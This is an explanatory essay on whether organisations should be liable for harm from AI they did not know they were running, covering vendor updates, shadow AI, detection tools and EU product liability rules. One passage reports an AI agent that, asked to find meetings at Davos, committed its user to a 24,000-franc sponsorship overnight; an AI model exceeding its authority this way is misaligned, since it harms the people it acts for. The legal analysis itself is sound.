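# Should deployers be liable for AI they did not know they were running?

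## How organisations come to run AI without knowing it

Liability for unrecognised AI concerns who pays when an organisation harms someone through AI it did not know it was running. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities, such as a hospital, bank or city government, is a deployer, and the company that supplies the software is the vendor. Deployers often choose and test their AI, and a court can then examine how well they did so. But vendors also add AI to products that customers bought years earlier for another purpose, suppliers use it in the services they sell, and employees sign up for it without telling anyone. If that AI harms someone, the deployer can truthfully say it did not know it was running it.

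Lawmakers and courts have broadly three options. They can hold the deployer liable regardless of what it knew, only if a reasonable check would have found the AI, or only if it knew about the AI. All three resemble existing rules in European and American law. The choice affects whether an injured person is compensated and how much an organisation gains by looking for AI in its systems.

An organisation can start running AI through a routine software update. Suppose a clinic's patients have sent written messages through the same system for years, and a nurse has read them in the order they arrived. The vendor then releases an update that uses a model to rank messages by urgency, based on their text. Nobody at the clinic notices, and the practice manager would sincerely say that the clinic doesn't use AI on its patients. A patient writes in about symptoms that need attention the same day, but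 the model ranks the message low. A nurse opens it two days later, and the patient suffers an injury that a prompt reply would have prevented.

### How the AI gets in

AI reached the clinic through a vendor update, a route that is hard to guard because organisations do most of their checking when they buy. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on 23 hours of interviews with staff of seven US cities, who described vendors introducing AI under contracts the city had already signed, a habit the study calls "scope creep". Two employees said vendors had refused to let their cities opt out of new AI features, and six described struggling to switch off features that had appeared in software their city could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. These interviewees had noticed the AI, and the sample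 leans towards large cities, which probably have more staff to notice it.

Contracts offer little protection here. In late 2025, the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds looked closely at some of the largest firms it supervises and found few contract terms dealing with changes to a supplier's model (APRA, 2026).

AI can also come in with a service, since an organisation that buys a result may never ask how the supplier produces it. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a public-sector parking study in which the vendor filmed parking activity and analysed the footage with AI. It also describes a purchase that nobody expected to involve AI but that ended up with an AI component that could affect how claims were decided. The agency's special checks for AI never applied, because officials decide at the start whether a purchase involves AI and the process does not return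 to that question. The clinic would be in the same position if an outside company it hired to answer its phones at night used AI to summarise the calls.

Sometimes everyone can see the tool and nobody thinks of it as AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a large international survey, gave its respondents email filters and search engines as examples of AI that works "behind the scenes", and plenty of offices would list neither if asked for their AI systems. The clinic would be a similar case if its nurses had noticed the messages coming in a different order and put it down to a new sort setting. Review by an IT department does not necessarily help. The city employees described checks for security, ease of use and compatibility, which rest on the assumption that software does what its programmers told it to do. The standard checks did not cover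 whether a system is often wrong, which is what one would most want to know about a model that ranks patients.

Employees also use AI for work without the organisation's approval, which is known as shadow AI. This is easy to do. Many of the cities let staff buy anything under a set price with a government purchasing card, and free tools automatically fell under the limit. An IT director in one of them, given the pseudonym Adrian, said his department could see little of what was bought below the limit. He recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), on AI in public institutions, adds that AI can bypass review through subscriptions and philanthropic donations. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, counting AI features inside approved business platforms as a source of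 shadow AI, along with personal accounts and consumer tools. The narrower definition is more useful for liability, because when an employee brings in a tool, at least one person in the organisation knows it is there.

### AI that nobody could find and AI that nobody looked for

Two clinics can be equally unaware that they are running AI for very different reasons. One might have received release notes with the line "messages now appear in order of predicted urgency" but never opened them, when five minutes of reading would have been enough to find out. The other might have received notes that mentioned only "performance improvements", asked the vendor's support desk, and been told that nothing had changed. The second clinic did what it could to find out.

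Real cases tend to fall between AI that customers could easily have discovered and AI that they could not. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* reports that vendors often left out basic facts about their systems until a city asked. As with the unopened release notes, customers could have discovered much unrecognised AI by checking. But asking did not always work. Vendors invoked intellectual property to avoid answering, and some would not complete the AI FactSheet, a form that *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) describes as 23 open-ended questions for public agencies to put to vendors before buying. A customer that is refused still does not know what is in the product, but it knows that the vendor will not say and can walk away, as one city did when a vendor called its performance figures proprietary. Few clinics, however, could replace their messaging system because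 a vendor did not answer an email.

An organisation can search its own computers for shadow AI, with mixed results. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain why in *Detecting Shadow AI*. A company's network shows only an encrypted connection, often to an address that many unrelated services share, and it shows nothing when a model runs on the laptop itself. Watching how programs behave is not enough either, because an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out) can behave exactly like an ordinary script that talks to some other online service. Canale and Soulis built a detector that also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, and tested it on 12 synthetic agents. It caught every agent in most runs and raised no false alarms on scripts that behaved like the agents, while two simpler rules based on behaviour alone flagged all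 of those scripts. But it detected an agent that ran only now and then in about one scan in three, and it missed very short-lived agents. The test ran on a single workstation, so the rates are a poor guide to a real office. Still, it seems that a diligent search finds much of the shadow AI and misses some.

Such a scan would not help the clinic if the ranking model runs on the vendor's servers, because the clinic's computers would look much the same before and after the update. In practice, the clinic could read what the vendor sends, ask whether it has added AI, and watch whether the order of messages has changed.

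Whether an organisation can find the AI it is running also depends on choices it made long before. One of the seven cities ran its AI review through a central purchasing system, and an employee there was "pretty confident" of catching any AI that came through it. In Adrian's city, departments could buy technology without consulting IT, so a free tool that the first city would have found could have gone unnoticed. A deployer may therefore be right that it could not have known about the AI on the day of an accident, even though it could have known had it made different choices years earlier. A court or legislature has to decide which period counts.

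### How common it is

Unrecognised AI is hard to survey, because respondents cannot report what they do not know about. The available figures measure things close to it.

The best figures concern shadow AI. A study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered about 48,000 people, of whom more than 32,000 were workers, in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Of these workers, 58% said they regularly and intentionally used AI at work. Canale and Soulis report from the same study that 70% relied on free public tools, against 42% who used tools their employer provided. They also report that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. These figures are self-reported, and many people would rather not admit such conduct, so the true rates could well be higher. But the 44% figure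 does not measure how many workers ran AI that their employers did not know about, because an employee can also break a policy by pasting the wrong data into an approved tool. Similarly, a worker who hides AI use from a manager may be using a tool that the IT department knows about.

The survey also leaves out the clinic's problem. Respondents were told to disregard AI operating behind the scenes when answering the question on use, so the 58% excludes embedded AI, the kind a vendor builds into a product bought for another purpose. Just under a quarter of employees said their organisation did not use AI at all, but a fair number of them were probably mistaken, given how much ordinary office software now contains it.

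The strongest evidence on embedded AI comes from a regulator, though it includes no percentages. APRA reported in April 2026 that firms increasingly receive AI inside software, platforms and developer tools, and cannot readily see the underlying models or who supplies them. It also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls, which many firms addressed only through written policy or after-the-fact detection. These were some of Australia's largest financial institutions, with close supervision and their own risk departments, so a clinic with one practice manager is unlikely to be doing better.

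Trade surveys provide the missing figures, though they deserve more caution. According to Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps*, 44% of respondents to one industry survey worried that employees were unaware of the AI inside their business software, and only 34% of organisations kept a formal inventory of their AI models. The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds* reports a poll of 235 senior security leaders in the US and UK, in which 75% of organisations had discovered unapproved AI tools in their systems. The organisations with the most unrecognised AI may well be among the other 25%, because an organisation that never looked for such tools would not have discovered any.

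LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports that DataGrail, which sells privacy-management software, reviewed the data protection documents of 2,400 business software providers. DataGrail found that 63.6% did not properly disclose the AI their subcontractors used. It has a commercial interest in a high figure, and all 2,400 providers advertise AI, so their customers had at least some warning. The review is still useful evidence that reading a provider's documents will not always reveal the AI its subcontractors use.

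Employees' unapproved use of AI is common on any reading of the figures, and embedded AI is routine in large organisations, but these surveys were not designed to measure how often either one hurts somebody.

### Three standards of liability

Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. The clinic is liable if its system caused the injury, even if nobody there knew or could have known about the model. The patient must still prove causation. In product liability law, the best-known form of strict liability, the patient must also prove a defect, meaning that the product did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. That law mainly covers those who make and sell products, so applying it to a clinic that only uses one would be a considerable step.

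Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *Contract Law and the Hand Formula* quotes the modern American formulation from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which says that a person is negligent who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". (The Restatements are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They do not bind courts, but courts often follow them.) The patient would argue that a careful clinic reads its vendor's release notes or spots a change in the order of its message queue. The patient could also argue more simply, without reference to AI, that a careful clinic does not leave any patient's message unopened for two days. If that argument succeeds, it hardly matters what the clinic knew about the software.

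Under a knowledge-based standard, a defendant is liable only if it knew the relevant fact or deliberately avoided learning it. The clinic as described would owe nothing, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the vendor. The clinic would be liable if someone in charge had known that a model was ranking the messages and had left it running with no one checking the bottom of the list. The result therefore depends largely on what counts as knowledge, and lawyers recognise several degrees of it.

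### Degrees of knowledge

Actual knowledge is awareness of a fact. The practice manager would have it after reading the release notes and understanding that software now decides which messages the nurses see first.

Wilful blindness ranks just below actual knowledge, and courts treat the two as nearly the same. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court intended this standard to be narrow, and said that it goes beyond both recklessness and negligence. In a passage that the Vermont Legislature's *Willful Blindness* (2024) reprints, the Court described such a defendant as one who "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". A manager who never opens release notes because of boredom or overwork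 does not meet the standard, however careless that is. A manager who hears from a neighbouring clinic that the update ranks patients, and then asks the vendor to stop sending the notes, probably does.

"Reason to know" and "should know" have different legal meanings. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, a person has "reason to know" a fact when the information they already have would lead a reasonably intelligent person to infer it. A person "should know" a fact when someone of reasonable prudence would find it out in performing a duty owed to another. According to the official comment, only "should know" implies a duty to someone else to find out the fact.

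The Connecticut Supreme Court (1991) quoted the section in a case that depended on this difference. Edward Furstein, a police officer, answered a burglar alarm at a house in West Hartford and was injured because its wooden deck was rotten. The owner, Rita Hill, lived in Florida, and no evidence showed that she had ever visited the property. A jury found for Furstein. The court reversed, holding that an officer on duty is a licensee, whom an owner must warn only of dangers she knows of or has reason to know of. The rot alone did not give Hill, in Florida, reason to know of it. Furstein argued that she would have discovered it if she had taken reasonable care, but the court answered that this confused having reason to know with a duty to inspect. Owners owe that duty to invitees, such as customers in a shop, but not to licensees like Furstein.

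The clinic is in much the same position as Hill. It had no information pointing to a ranking model, so it would not be liable under a "reason to know" rule. Under a "should know" rule, the result depends on whether a clinic owes its patients a duty to find out what its software does with their messages. Many people would say it does, because patients are much more like the shop's customers than a policeman on the back deck. A knowledge standard, strictly applied, extends only to wilful blindness, while negligence extends to what a deployer "should know". "Reason to know" lies between them, and a legislature could attach it to either.

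Courts do not always use the term "constructive knowledge" consistently. It normally means knowledge the law attributes to someone who would have learned the fact by taking reasonable care, which is close to "should know", but the Connecticut court used it as another name for "reason to know". A statute that makes deployers liable on "constructive knowledge" without defining the term could therefore be much weaker than its drafters intended.

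Organisations raise a further difficulty because they know things only through documents and people. Under the partnership rules in Minnesota Statutes' *Knowledge and Notice*, a person has notice of a fact once a notification is duly delivered to their place of business, whether or not anyone reads it. If a similar rule governed injury claims, the unopened release notes would count against the clinic from the day they arrived. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) examines the rules of imputation, under which the law sometimes treats an employer as knowing what its employee knows. Nobody at the clinic knew about the ranking model, so there was nothing to impute, whereas with shadow AI the employee using it always knows. If a nurse had been pasting patients' messages into a public chatbot to sort them, a court could find that the clinic knew, even if its managers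 did not.

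## The case for liability regardless of fault

If liability depends on what the clinic knew, the patient has to prove something that happened inside the clinic. The patient never saw the vendor's emails and cannot say who opened the release notes. If the practice manager says "I never read them", a court often cannot tell whether that is true. Under strict liability, nobody has to settle what the clinic knew, because the patient only has to prove causation.

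Easier proof matters most when injuries are modest. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, points out that harm from AI can be expensive to prove compared with the sum at stake, and people in that position tend not to sue. A negligence rule could provide part of this advantage. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for companies that develop the most advanced models, but he would let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction alone. That inference is much weaker against a deployer, because a bad ranking is some evidence of how the vendor built the model but hardly any evidence of how the clinic behaved.

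Ease of proof would be an equally good reason for suing the vendor. The argument for holding the clinic liable starts from control and benefit. Bertolini would put liability on whoever controls an AI system's operation and profits from it, following a Latin maxim that whoever takes the advantages of a thing takes its disadvantages too. The clinic picked the messaging system, told its patients to use it and saves staff time with it. The patient had no say in the software and no way to guard against it. An English judge reasoned similarly in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine burnt a haystack. The judge, quoted by Ramakrishnan, wrote that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay for the damage", and that a machine which cannot earn enough to pay for its damage ought to be suppressed. The principle is less obviously right for software, such as a messaging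 system, that hardly ever hurts anyone.

The clinic can also spread the loss across thousands of patients by insuring against injuries and adding the premium to its fees. This is cheaper than having each patient insure against software they have never heard of. Bertolini notes that a business can pass on more of the cost when its customers have little choice but to keep buying. If an insurer or a government sets the clinic's fees, the clinic would have to absorb more of the cost.

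### How much software a firm takes on

Economists also argue that liability regardless of fault discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity. Courts in negligence cases look at how carefully someone acted, but seldom at whether they should have done the activity so much. In Ramakrishnan's illustration, a truck driver takes a much longer road to the grocery store because it is a little prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for that choice. If drivers had to pay for every injury they caused, however careful they were, he would take the scenic road only when the view was worth more to him than the added risk to others.

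Suppose the ranking saves the clinic $20,000 a year in nurses' time, but delayed messages do $25,000 of harm to patients in an average year, even when the clinic takes all reasonable care. Under negligence, a careful clinic pays nothing, so it keeps the feature and gains $20,000 while its patients lose $25,000. Under strict liability, it can expect to pay $25,000 a year, so it switches the feature off.

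But this clinic does not know that the feature exists, so it cannot switch it off. It does know that it runs, say, thirty programs whose vendors can change them overnight. Strict liability attaches a possible cost to each program, which gives the clinic a reason to buy fewer or to pay more for a vendor that announces its changes. This incentive is poorly targeted, because the clinic often cannot tell which of the thirty is the risky one. Whether strict liability would also make the clinic search for AI is a separate question.

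The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the activity-level argument about frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. In Ramakrishnan's summary of *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), Weil argues that a negligence court can only ask which further precaution the defendant should have taken, and that no such precaution exists when the harm comes from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. American courts have said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who argued that its model was unpredictable.

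Ramakrishnan's reply works less well for deployers. It relies on social norms, which accept ordinary driving, even scenic detours, but not the release of a dangerous model. Using office software that updates itself is much closer to driving. A jury would be unlikely to call a clinic careless for that, so a clinic that asked its vendor about the update and received a false answer would owe nothing in negligence. Its patient would be in the position that worries Weil, injured but unable to point to a precaution the clinic should have taken. Still, Weil's case concerns companies that know they are releasing something they do not fully understand, and the clinic had no such warning.

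### The comparison with an employee

Suppose a receptionist had sorted the messages and carelessly put the urgent one at the bottom. The clinic would have to pay, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. It would not matter whether the practice manager knew how the receptionist sorted messages. A company is liable even for a worker whom a branch office hired without telling headquarters.

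The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies used this comparison in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It proposed that a firm using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be as liable for the technology as it would be for the human. Otherwise an injured person could receive less because the firm had replaced a person with a machine. In the clinic's case, this seems the best argument for liability, because it doesn't require anyone to think of messaging software as dangerous, and it treats the manager's ignorance of the AI as the law already treats ignorance of what the receptionist was doing.

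Vicarious liability does not go quite as far as strict liability, because an employer pays only if the employee did something wrong. A court would therefore have to decide whether the model ranked the message badly. The expert group would judge the technology by the standard for human helpers until it outperforms them, and after that by comparable technology the operator could be expected to use. Ramakrishnan thinks these comparisons fail for general-purpose models. If a household assistant that runs a whole smart home causes a fire, there is no obvious human to compare it with. If nearly every doctor relies on the same diagnostic model, comparing the model with doctors means comparing it with itself. The clinic's model is an easier case, since a court can ask whether a careful nurse reading the same words would have ranked the message so low.

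An employer's liability is also limited to what an employee does as part of the job. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao observes that the usual legal language about the scope of someone's authority could support either side. The clinic's model only sorted messages, so this difficulty does not arise.

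The vendor is a harder case. A client is not generally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, and the vendor, who built the model and can change it at will, looks more like a contractor than a receptionist. The clinic could neither instruct the model nor dismiss it. But the model was doing the clinic's own work, deciding which patients a nurse would hear from first, so courts could reasonably go either way. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars a defendant that used an AI system from pleading that the system acted autonomously. The clinic, however, would plead that it did not know the AI was there.

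### Who supports strict liability, and for whom

Neither the expert group nor Bertolini proposes strict liability for everyone who uses AI. The group wrote that a technology's novelty alone does not justify strict liability. It would reserve strict liability for technology that can typically cause significant harm, comparable to the risks that already carry it. For the time being, the group had in mind mainly things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. One of its examples is a factory robot that leaves its path, goes out into the street and hits a passer-by.

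The group's case for strict liability does not cover the clinic. The group doubted that strict liability suits surgical robots, which stay in one place and expose few people to risk, because the patients already have contractual protection. A program that sorts a clinic's messages does not move around either. For technology without an increased risk, the group would require users to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, and would hold them liable if they failed through their own fault. On this view, the patient would have to rely on those duties or on the comparison with an employee.

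Bertolini goes further, but only for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. For those, he would abandon fault and leave force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, as nearly the only defence. He is open to one exception, where the injured person was totally reckless, but has none for a deployer that did not know it was running the AI. He would leave lower-risk AI to ordinary law, because the Act defines AI so broadly that a strict rule for all of it could cover a smart toothbrush.

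It is unclear whether the clinic's system counts as high-risk. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, but the vendor could argue that sorting a clinic's inbox is a less serious task. Bertolini objects that a provider can document its own view that a system is not high-risk and that no authority then settles the matter, so courts could disagree about the same product. He wants official certification before any strict rule applies. Without it, the clinic's liability would depend on how a model it had never heard of was classified.

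Bertolini is also concerned with whom the injured person should sue. He imagines a man with a bionic arm who drives off the road and dies. The man may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it badly, and finding out which would be slow and costly. If the law made everyone who might be responsible liable for the full damage, each would insure against the whole risk, and the total cost would be needlessly high. He would rather have the injured person sue one party, the last one in contact with them who controlled the system, and let that party recover from the others. In the clinic example, that party is the clinic. Alternatively, he would accept strict liability for both the provider and the deployer, using the AI Act's categories.

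No EU law now contains this rule. Bertolini hoped to build it into the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission later withdrew the proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

### The vendor could have prevented the harm more cheaply

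The vendor could have tested the model on old messages before releasing it, or limited how long any message could wait, and doing so once would have covered all its customers. A clinic cannot test a model it has never heard of. The vendor is plainly what lawyers and economists call the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

The expert group debated this, especially for self-driving cars, whose accidents will come mostly from failing technology and rarely from their owners. They decided that strict liability should rest on whichever operator has more control over the risk. They distinguished a frontend operator, who decides to use the technology and benefits from it, from a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and supports it. They thought the owner usually has more control, but that continuous updates can matter more than switching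 a system on. A vendor that puts a new ranking model into a clinic's software overnight closely fits their description of a backend operator. If strict liability applied to such software, the group's test would probably make the vendor liable.

Supporters of deployer liability have some answers. The group noted that if producers had to insure against accidents, owners would pay the premiums anyway through higher prices, so who pays first may matter less than it seems. The patient also knows the clinic and has probably never heard of the vendor. And the clinic can have somebody open every message by the end of the day, an inexpensive precaution that requires no knowledge of AI. That would have caught the model's mistake, and it would catch a receptionist's too. But not every deployer has such a check. A firm that buys finished credit reports may see nothing in them that looks late or out of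 order.

Bertolini goes further, arguing that liability does little to make firms careful, that reputation and safety regulation do more, and that the point of strict liability is therefore to compensate people. If he is right, it hardly matters that the clinic could not have tested the model. But the activity-level argument would then be much weaker, because it assumes that firms respond to the damages they expect to pay. A supporter of strict liability therefore cannot rely fully on both arguments. The compensation argument is probably safer for unrecognised AI, since a deployer cannot respond precisely to a risk it has not identified.

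### Small firms might give up useful software

Ranking may also help patients. Suppose the clinic's model gets some urgent messages read sooner, which is worth $10,000 a year to those patients, but the clinic cannot charge them for it. The total benefit is now $30,000 against $25,000 of harm, so people are better off overall with the model. Under strict liability, the clinic still compares its own $20,000 saving with a $25,000 bill and switches the model off. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for AI in general, and gives vaccines as an example of a valuable product that liability has probably driven from the market or made scarcer.

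Supporters reply that governments should subsidise activities that benefit others and let the people who carry them out pay for the harm they cause. Weil has recommended grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could be targeted well enough. For example, a grant for buying messaging software would give the clinic no reason to leave the ranking switched on, because its liability for delayed messages would stay the same.

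Bertolini thinks uncertainty also discourages adoption, and that a firm can insure against a predictable bill and include it in its prices. That is plausible for a hospital chain, but less so for a clinic with one practice manager, which would have to insure against software it cannot list. The vaccine example does not settle the question either, because manufacturers selling to millions of people face a very different risk from a business that uses one program.

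### Recovering the money from the vendor

Much of the case for holding the clinic liable first depends on whether it can then recover the money from the vendor. Bertolini would write a right of recovery into the law. He expects a business that has paid for the same malfunction many times to combine its losses into one claim worth bringing, which no single injured person could do. But a clinic with one injured patient has only one loss, and its contract may limit what the vendor owes.

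The clinic also needs evidence, and the record of how the model ranked the message is probably on the vendor's servers. The expert group proposed requiring producers to build in logging where appropriate and proportionate. If the records were missing, a court would presume against the defendant whatever they should have proved. A deployer that had to pay because of that presumption could recover from the producer that had failed to provide logging. Without such a rule, strict liability could leave the clinic paying for a mistake it had no part in and cannot prove.

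### The clinic under strict liability

If a strict liability rule covered the model, the clinic that questioned its vendor would owe its patients as much as the clinic that ignored the release notes. Bertolini accepts this because he holds that liability implies no blame, but it will still seem harsh to the clinic that asked.

The patient has to show that the ranking made a difference. If the nurses were already two days behind, the message would have waited just as long under the old system, and the model did not cause the delay. The patient also has to learn that a model was involved. A clinic that does not know it runs AI cannot tell the patient's lawyer, and may blame the delay on a busy week. The patient would then bring an ordinary negligence claim over the unopened message, and strict liability for AI would never come up.

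## How the new EU product liability rules treat unrecognised AI

The European Union has strict liability for software, but it falls mainly on the companies that make and supply the software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawyers call the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Each member state must write the directive into its own national law. Under it, the patient in the clinic example would have a good claim against the vendor and usually none against the clinic. But some deployers count as manufacturers without realising it, and proving that they did not know about the AI does not help them.

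### Software, defects and fault

The 1985 law covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new Directive includes software in its definition of a product. Under its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, this applies whether a program is stored on the customer's device or supplied by subscription through the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The clinic's messaging system is therefore a product, even if the ranking model runs entirely on the vendor's servers. The rules don't cover free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

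The Directive does not treat information as a product, so nobody can sue under it over a mistake in an e-book. In the clinic's case, it seems weak for a vendor to argue that a ranked inbox merely gives nurses information, because the update changed which message a nurse opened first, and the recitals accept that software can cause damage simply by running. The argument would be stronger for a program that prints a risk score beside each patient's name without changing the order.

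The injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, though rules on disclosure and presumptions make this somewhat easier. A vendor is liable for a defective model however much testing it did.

Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety that the law requires or that the public at large may expect, not by the patient's own expectations or the vendor's own standards. They also consider the product's foreseeable use and its ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

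One bad ranking does not prove a defect. Nurses also misjudge messages, and perhaps the public is entitled to expect only that a ranking tool makes few such mistakes, or that it never leaves a message at the bottom of the list for two days. A product is also not defective just because a better one exists. Even under strict liability, the patient can lose if the court finds that the model was about as safe as it should have been.

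### Why a mere user does not pay

Article 8 of the Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of any defective component that made the product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If there is neither, liability falls on a fulfilment service provider, which is a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable only in limited circumstances. Article 8 does not list organisations that buy and use a product.

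The clinic supplies care to its patients, and the Directive does not apply to services as such. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. In his view, this doesn't make her a manufacturer, and she remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules.

The German government (Bundesregierung) argues in the notes to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that manufacturers should be liable because they are usually best placed to avoid defects. This is the argument that the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider, and it fits the clinic's update about as well as any case. The Directive has no equivalent of the expert group's frontend operator, who is liable as the user of the technology.

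A member state would have some room to make deployers liable without fault. The Directive bars member states from making its rules stricter or looser, but it allows national claims based on something other than a product's defect. Its recitals give the example of operators' strict liability for harm from genetically engineered organisms. A national law could therefore probably make a clinic liable for its software's mistakes as it is for its receptionist's. A law that made the clinic liable as if it had manufactured a defective product would be much harder to defend.

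### Own names, commissioned software and home-made tools

Article 4 defines "manufacturer" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term includes anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name, trademark or another distinguishing feature on a product. According to the recitals, this is because doing so gives the impression that they took part in production or accept responsibility for it.

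Suppose the vendor offers the clinic a version of the patient app that carries the clinic's name and logo and doesn't mention the vendor. If the clinic supplies this version to patients, it may count as the app's manufacturer, along with the vendor, and would then also answer for any ranking model that is part of the app. Giving the app away makes no difference, because the Directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge. The clinic could argue that it isn't the manufacturer if the opening screen named the vendor as the maker, since patients would then have less reason to think the clinic had built the app. Clinics order these branded versions because patients find them reassuring, and the practice manager who approves the logo is unlikely to be thinking about liability.

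An organisation that has a product designed or manufactured for it also counts as the manufacturer. A hospital group that commissions a booking system from a software house is therefore the system's manufacturer, even if nobody at the hospital group wrote any of the code. If the software house builds the system around somebody else's model and doesn't mention it, the hospital group is the manufacturer of a product containing AI that it doesn't know is there.

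The definition of a manufacturer also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, but the first use of a home-made tool in the course of business counts as putting it into service. So if the clinic's own technician writes a program that uses a public AI model to sort messages, the clinic may be strictly liable to its patients for the program's defects.

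The Directive comes closest to covering shadow AI through its definition of a manufacturer. A nurse who pastes messages into a chatbot each morning and asks which are urgent is using a product, which probably doesn't make the clinic a manufacturer. If she instead has the chatbot write a small program to sort the messages and leaves it running every night, she has arguably developed a product. National law determines whether her work counts as the clinic's own, and the question is harder if her manager had forbidden it. The distinction has little to do with risk, since in both cases a model decides whom to call first.

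### AI inside a product the deployer sells

Some organisations sell products that contain AI. For example, a company might make a home blood-pressure monitor with an app that warns users about dangerous readings. It licenses the warning module from a software house, and the contract lets the software house send updates straight to users. One update replaces a fixed threshold with a trained model, but the notes mention only "improved accuracy". The model fails to flag a reading that the old threshold would have caught, and a user has a stroke.

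The Directive defines a "component" as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it. This can be a raw material, code, or a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. The warning module is plainly a component, whatever technique it uses.

The next question is whether the component was within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it integrates or supplies a component, including a software update, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company. The monitor company agreed that the software house would send updates, so the module was within its control.

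Article 8 makes the monitor company liable for damage from a defective component within its control. A court does not have to ask whether the company knew that the component contained AI. The company authorised the component and its updates when it signed the contract.

The company might argue that it consented to a simple threshold, not a trained model. This argument is very weak under an ordinary contract that lets the software house improve the module as it sees fit. It would be fair if the contract had banned AI and the software house had ignored the ban, because the company could then say it had not authorised the update. Even then, the argument would probably fail if the company could itself send updates to the monitor, since that ability gives it control regardless of what it agreed to.

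The recitals give a similar example about a smart television. Its maker presents it as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker, even though the defect arose after the sale.

A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit an add-on. If a user of the blood-pressure monitor links it to an AI health coach that the company has never dealt with, the company is not liable for the coach.

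If one of the company's engineers builds a free open-source model from a public repository into the app, the company is liable for defects in that model. The volunteers who published it are not liable, because they never placed a product on the market. The company is liable even if the engineer told nobody, because the engineer's integration of the model counts as the company's own.

### Modifying, importing and handing on a product

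A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. For some products, EU and national safety rules define what counts as substantial. For the rest, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

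The vendor's ranking update doesn't make the clinic a modifier, even if somebody at the clinic clicked "install", because the vendor supplied it. The result could be different if the clinic's IT contractor connected another company's add-on, described as a "smart filter", that used a model to sort the messages. The add-on would turn an inbox ordered by arrival into a triage tool that could put an urgent message at the bottom. The test concerns what the change did to the product, even if the clinic thought of the add-on as a minor convenience.

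Whether the clinic's modification could make it liable also depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which the clinic has almost certainly never seen. It would have to ask the vendor. A clinic that would otherwise be liable can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that the modification didn't affect.

The clinic does not become an importer just by buying software from an American vendor for its own use. An importer places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, which means supplying it to somebody else. If the clinic hands patients an American monitoring device that nobody has sold in the EU before, it becomes an importer and is liable as though it had made the device.

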